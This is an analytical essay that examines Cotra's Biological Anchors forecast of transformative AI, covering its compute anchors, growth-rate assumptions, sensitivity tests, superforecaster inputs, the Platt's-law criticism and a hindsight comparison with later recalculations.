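The first half of the model estimates the computation needed to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods. As *Biological Anchors* explains, Cotra began with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a human brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. She took 10¹⁵ as the central figure and assumed that an AI would need ten times as many. She then worked out how large a neural network running at that speed would be, and used the known relation between a network's size and its training needs to estimate the computation required to train it.

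The computation needed for training depends heavily on the "horizon", the time before the network gets feedback on its performance. Cotra considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, and each needs a thousand times more computation than the one before. Two of her other anchors don't use this calculation. One counts the operations a brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the other counts those of every nervous system in evolutionary history. For the last anchor, she treated the human genome as a much smaller network with a long horizon and applied the same calculation.

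| Anchor | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI, Cotra left the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low. She based each weight on how plausible she found the anchor, so no measurement could have determined them. Even the brain's speed, the input closest to a measurement, was uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

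The second half of the model estimates when somebody could afford the training. It needs three rates of change.

| Input | What the evidence showed | What Cotra assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | The computation needed for one image-recognition task halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019 | The computation needed halves every 2–3 years |
| Price of computation | It had recently halved every 3–4 years, more slowly than in earlier decades | It halves every 2.5 years |
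| Spending on the largest training run | It was rising steeply from about $1 million | It reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years, up to 1% of GDP |

Cotra based each assumption on a trend, then departed from it. She expected prices to fall faster than they recently had, partly because new chips looked promising, which makes the forecast date earlier. She also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than in the image-recognition study, which makes it later. For spending, she extended the existing trend to 2025 and then slowed it. Even so, a single training run might cost $100 billion in 2040, about as much as the Manhattan Project would cost if it took the same share of the American economy today.

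### How stable was 2052?

Alexander tested the result by changing several inputs at once. He gave the human-lifetime anchor more weight, cut the limit on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and lowered economic growth from 3% a year to 2%. He also set the halving times at 1.5 years for algorithms and 3.5 years for prices. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Four of the six anchors gave dates between 2030 and 2070, while under the other two, transformative AI probably wouldn't arrive this century.

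Alexander was nervous that such uncertain methods agreed so well. But the date stayed stable partly because his changes cancelled out. Under Cotra's combined rates for prices and algorithms, what a dollar can achieve doubles about 0.8 times a year. Alexander slowed one rate and sped up the other, which raised the total to about 0.95 doublings a year and moved the date earlier. His changes to spending and economic growth then moved it later.

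The agreement among the anchors is also less impressive than it sounds. Half of the period from 2020 to 2100 lies within twenty years of 2050, so if six dates were chosen at random from that period, four or more would fall that close to 2050 about a third of the time.

The anchors also agree because effective compute, the computation available for training adjusted for better algorithms, grows exponentially. At Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, spending grows about 1.4-fold a year, the computation a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold, and better algorithms add another factor of 1.3. Together, these make effective compute grow about 2.4-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.7 years. Horizons of minutes and hours, which differ a thousandfold in the compute they require, are then only eight years apart. The smallest and largest anchors differ by a factor of a hundred quadrillion, which takes about 45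 years of growth to cover.

All the anchors share this growth rate, so their agreement is not evidence that the rate is right. If effective compute grows tenfold in half the time Cotra assumed, the wait for every anchor halves. Alexander later noted that the estimate barely changes if one drops every anchor except the one based on the human brain with a horizon of hours to days. The median then depends on one mid-range anchor and three growth rates.

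Hadshar (2023) describes a harder test of those rates in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked superforecasters about spending, prices and algorithms in its 2022 tournament. Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and kept her anchors unchanged.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
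| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The median moved forty years later, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow slowly. With the most aggressive of their plausible inputs it was about 2065, and with the most conservative it fell after 2100. (The questions did not match Cotra's inputs exactly. The one on algorithms, for example, was about image recognition only.)

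These inputs were no better than hers. By 2023 someone had already spent more on a training run than the superforecasters expected for 2024. The superforecasters also didn't endorse the result. They gave transformative AI less than a 4% chance by 2070, while the model, with their inputs, gave it about 35%. But the exercise shows that informed people could disagree about the growth rates by enough to move the date four decades, so the model's structure did not determine the thirty-year result.

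### Would the method have given 2050 in other years?

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the imagined foundation says that the same method would also have pointed to about 2050 if used in earlier years. This is possible if, between one use and the next, the computation people can afford grows as expected and the estimated requirement falls as algorithms improve.

The second condition may fail. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passes on an observation by the commenter David Schneider-Joseph about how Cotra compared AI with the brain. She relied partly on other cases in which engineers had copied nature, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. These suggested that AI would be a few hundred times less efficient than a brain. But kidneys and leaves provide no information about the algorithms of 2020, and Schneider-Joseph thought the comparison would have given much the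 same answer twenty years earlier or later.

If so, anyone repeating the method would start from the same requirement each time and ignore the progress made in between. Algorithms supply about 30% of the growth in Cotra's model, measured in factors of ten, so the date would slip by about 0.3 years per year. The method would have given 2043 in 1990 and 2046 in 2000. Those dates are close enough to 2050 to support the foundation's reply, and the slip is far smaller than the one year per year that the moving-date version of Platt's law requires.

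This calculation assumes that spending and prices had always changed at Cotra's rates, but they had not. The largest training runs began to grow much faster around 2010, so a forecaster in 2000 would have had little reason to expect a billion-dollar run by 2025. The calculation also depends on knowing how much training a network of a given size needs, which researchers worked out only shortly before the report. Choosing different past trends could move the dates for earlier years by decades.

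Later uses of the method are better evidence, because the people who ran it did not know the answer in advance. Davidson's 2023 version, which adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development, gave 2043. A 2025 recalculation of his model gave about 2030, so the date moved earlier rather than staying at 2050 or receding.

### Where judgement came in

Cotra's least certain input was algorithmic progress. In a passage that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints, she wrote that she had done "very little research" on it and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which compared six image-recognition systems. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy. Christiano told her that an older study of six other fields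 was consistent with the computation needed halving every 13 to 36 months.

She then lengthened the halving time and wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to go. Yudkowsky was joking about this kind of freedom. Someone who felt that 2045 was too soon could have assumed slightly slower algorithmic progress and given respectable reasons for it.

But her reasons were good at the time. Researchers can aim directly at an image-recognition benchmark, whereas nobody could measure progress towards a transformative AI that did not exist. Such an AI might also need advances in several areas at once, such as vision, language and movement. She added that some readers would prefer to adjust the figure in the other direction. Another of her departures from the evidence made the date earlier. If she had used the recent trend in prices, which were halving about every 3.5 years, the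 median would have been roughly three years later.

Cotra also had to decide how to interpret the model's result, which is the date when one expensive way of building transformative AI becomes affordable. Somebody might find a cheaper way sooner, which would make the date an upper bound. But a lack of data, testing or regulatory approval might delay an AI that a company could already afford to train. She treated the date as a central estimate, and acknowledged that she was weighing together many considerations that a fully transparent analysis would separate. The middle is a natural choice when two errors of unknown size point in opposite directions, but nobody can check whether it is right.

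In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky wrote that he and Cotra both tended to adjust their dates later for "burden of proof" reasons, and that he did so more than she did. The adjustment is visible in his own median of about 2060, eight years after the report's, but it is hard to find in Cotra's. According to Hadshar, the model gave about a 46% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050, and Cotra's overall median was 2050, so if anything she moved the model's date about two years earlier.

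A burden of proof can be reasonable, since most confident predictions of a world-changing technology within a few decades have failed. It should affect how much we trust a model, but if it also affects the model's inputs, the same doubt is counted twice. Karnofsky's remark was about how much to trust the model, so it can't settle the dispute, which is about whether the same doubt also affected the inputs.

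A commenter on Alexander's 2026 post suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's date in advance. In the commenter's view, if she had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed something else until the answer sounded reasonable again. The commenter's evidence was her 2022 revision, which moved in the same direction as opinion around her. She had attributed it largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events. The revision also changed about five parts of the model, so in 2020 she could have reached an earlier date in other ways.

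Alexander replied that looking more closely had made him believe this less. Only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote, and he thought nearly everything else in the model had turned out about right. Cotra's revision also counts against the charge in its original form. It put the median at 2040, only 18 years ahead, whereas a forecaster aiming for thirty years would have left it near 2052. Someone aiming for whatever her colleagues currently found reasonable might have made the same revision, but that bias differs from the one in Platt's law because it would produce thirty-year forecasts only while colleagues found thirty years reasonable.

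### The forecast in hindsight

John Crox, who published the recalculation of Davidson's model in 2025, had five more years of data and took his figures from Epoch AI. By those figures, the physical computation used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year. Better algorithms contributed another factor of 3.0, whereas Cotra had assumed 1.3. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year.

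Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold annual growth. That appears to be a slip, because 3.6 is Epoch's figure for the growth of physical computation alone, and Cotra's own rates multiply to about 2.4. The difference affects a rough estimate of what the report would have forecast with better inputs. Growing 3.6-fold a year for 32 years comes to about 17.8 factors of ten. At 10.7-fold a year, the same growth takes about 17 years, which gives 2037. Growing 2.4-fold a year for 32 years comes to only about twelve factors of ten, the distance Alexander mentions elsewhere in the post, and at 10.7-fold that takes less than 12 years.

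The table changes the inputs one at a time and keeps the distance at twelve factors of ten.

| Algorithms | Physical computation | Growth of effective compute per year | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rate (1.3) | Cotra's rate (1.8) | 2.4-fold | 2052 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, unadjusted (1.7) | Cotra's rate (1.8) | 3.1-fold | 2045 |
| Epoch's rate (3.0) | Cotra's rate (1.8) | 5.5-fold | 2036 |
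| Epoch's rate (3.0) | Epoch's rate (3.6) | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

About seven of the twenty years between the first date and the last come from Cotra's decision to assume slower algorithmic progress than the published rate. Another eight or nine come from the published rate itself, which was far too slow for the most advanced AI. Alexander explains that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Hernandez and Brown had chosen an easy task, where most of the improvements had already happened, while the hardest tasks still had plenty of room for improvement. Cotra had instead expected a narrow benchmark to exaggerate progress.

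The last four or five years of the difference come from physical computation, and it would be unfair to count them as an error. The 1.8 in the table is Cotra's rate for the years after 2025. For the five years before that, she expected spending to rise about fourfold a year, from about $1 million to $1 billion, which would have made physical computation grow faster than it did. Whether she was too cautious about the later years depends on what companies spend from now on.

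Growth of 10.7-fold a year may not last until 2032. The largest training run that year would need nearly five million times as much physical computation as in 2020. If the price of computation fell at Cotra's rate, that run would cost about $200 billion, close to the limit she set. The figure for algorithms is also uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, but warns against trusting the exact numbers.

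The arithmetic also uses a single number for the requirement, while the report spread its probability over many. Cotra's full model may depend less on algorithmic progress than the table does, since Hadshar found that slowing the superforecasters' rate of progress barely changed the output. And since 2024, AI has improved partly because companies let it reason for longer before answering, and effective compute for training doesn't include that extra reasoning.

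Crox's date of 2030 is weaker support for the method than it looks, because only part of the change came from replacing guesses with measurements. Epoch's growth figures alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation of the economy about 5,000-fold, because he estimated that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work of AI research. He considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible and said that the figure was hard to ground in data. Together, the two changes gave late 2028 in his central scenario. His more aggressive and more conservative scenarios gave 2026 and 2035, and the average was about 2030.

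So the revised forecast also depends on a number its author had to estimate by judgment. Alexander remarks that 2030 fits the current mood among forecasters, but the report's date also matched the Metaculus forecast when he reviewed the report in 2022. In both cases, agreement with other people's dates is poor evidence that a forecast is right. AGI had not arrived by December 2026, so nobody can yet score either forecast.

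### One wrong number

Alexander finds the report's history encouraging for forecasters, because correcting one parameter would have brought it very close to current estimates. The same fact also supports the first step of Yudkowsky's criticism, that the evidence available in 2020 did not determine the date. The report's author had barely researched that parameter, yet changing it could move the date by 16 years, from 2052 to 2036.

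Other critics had noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that computation would keep getting cheaper. He mentioned almost in passing that its forecast for algorithms was based on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices.

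Hobbhahn's criticism weakens the imagined foundation's defence in the dialogue that the report had very wide margins. They were wide mainly because the anchors differed so much. The report gave only a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, and so an even smaller chance by the earlier date Crox calculated. If Cotra had allowed for the possibility that algorithms would improve threefold a year, her forecast would have given much more probability to early dates, even with the same median.

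The mistake gives much less support to the second step of the charge, that a sense of what sounds reasonable steered the choices. Cotra did have some freedom to choose the rate, which she would have needed to aim for a date thirty years away. But the unadjusted rate from the only recent study gives 2045, or 25 years ahead, and her adjusted rate gives 32 years. Both are within about five years of Platt's number, and the adjustment moved the forecast from below thirty to above it. Yudkowsky would have made the same complaint about a researcher who had never heard the usual forecasts and used the published rate unchanged.
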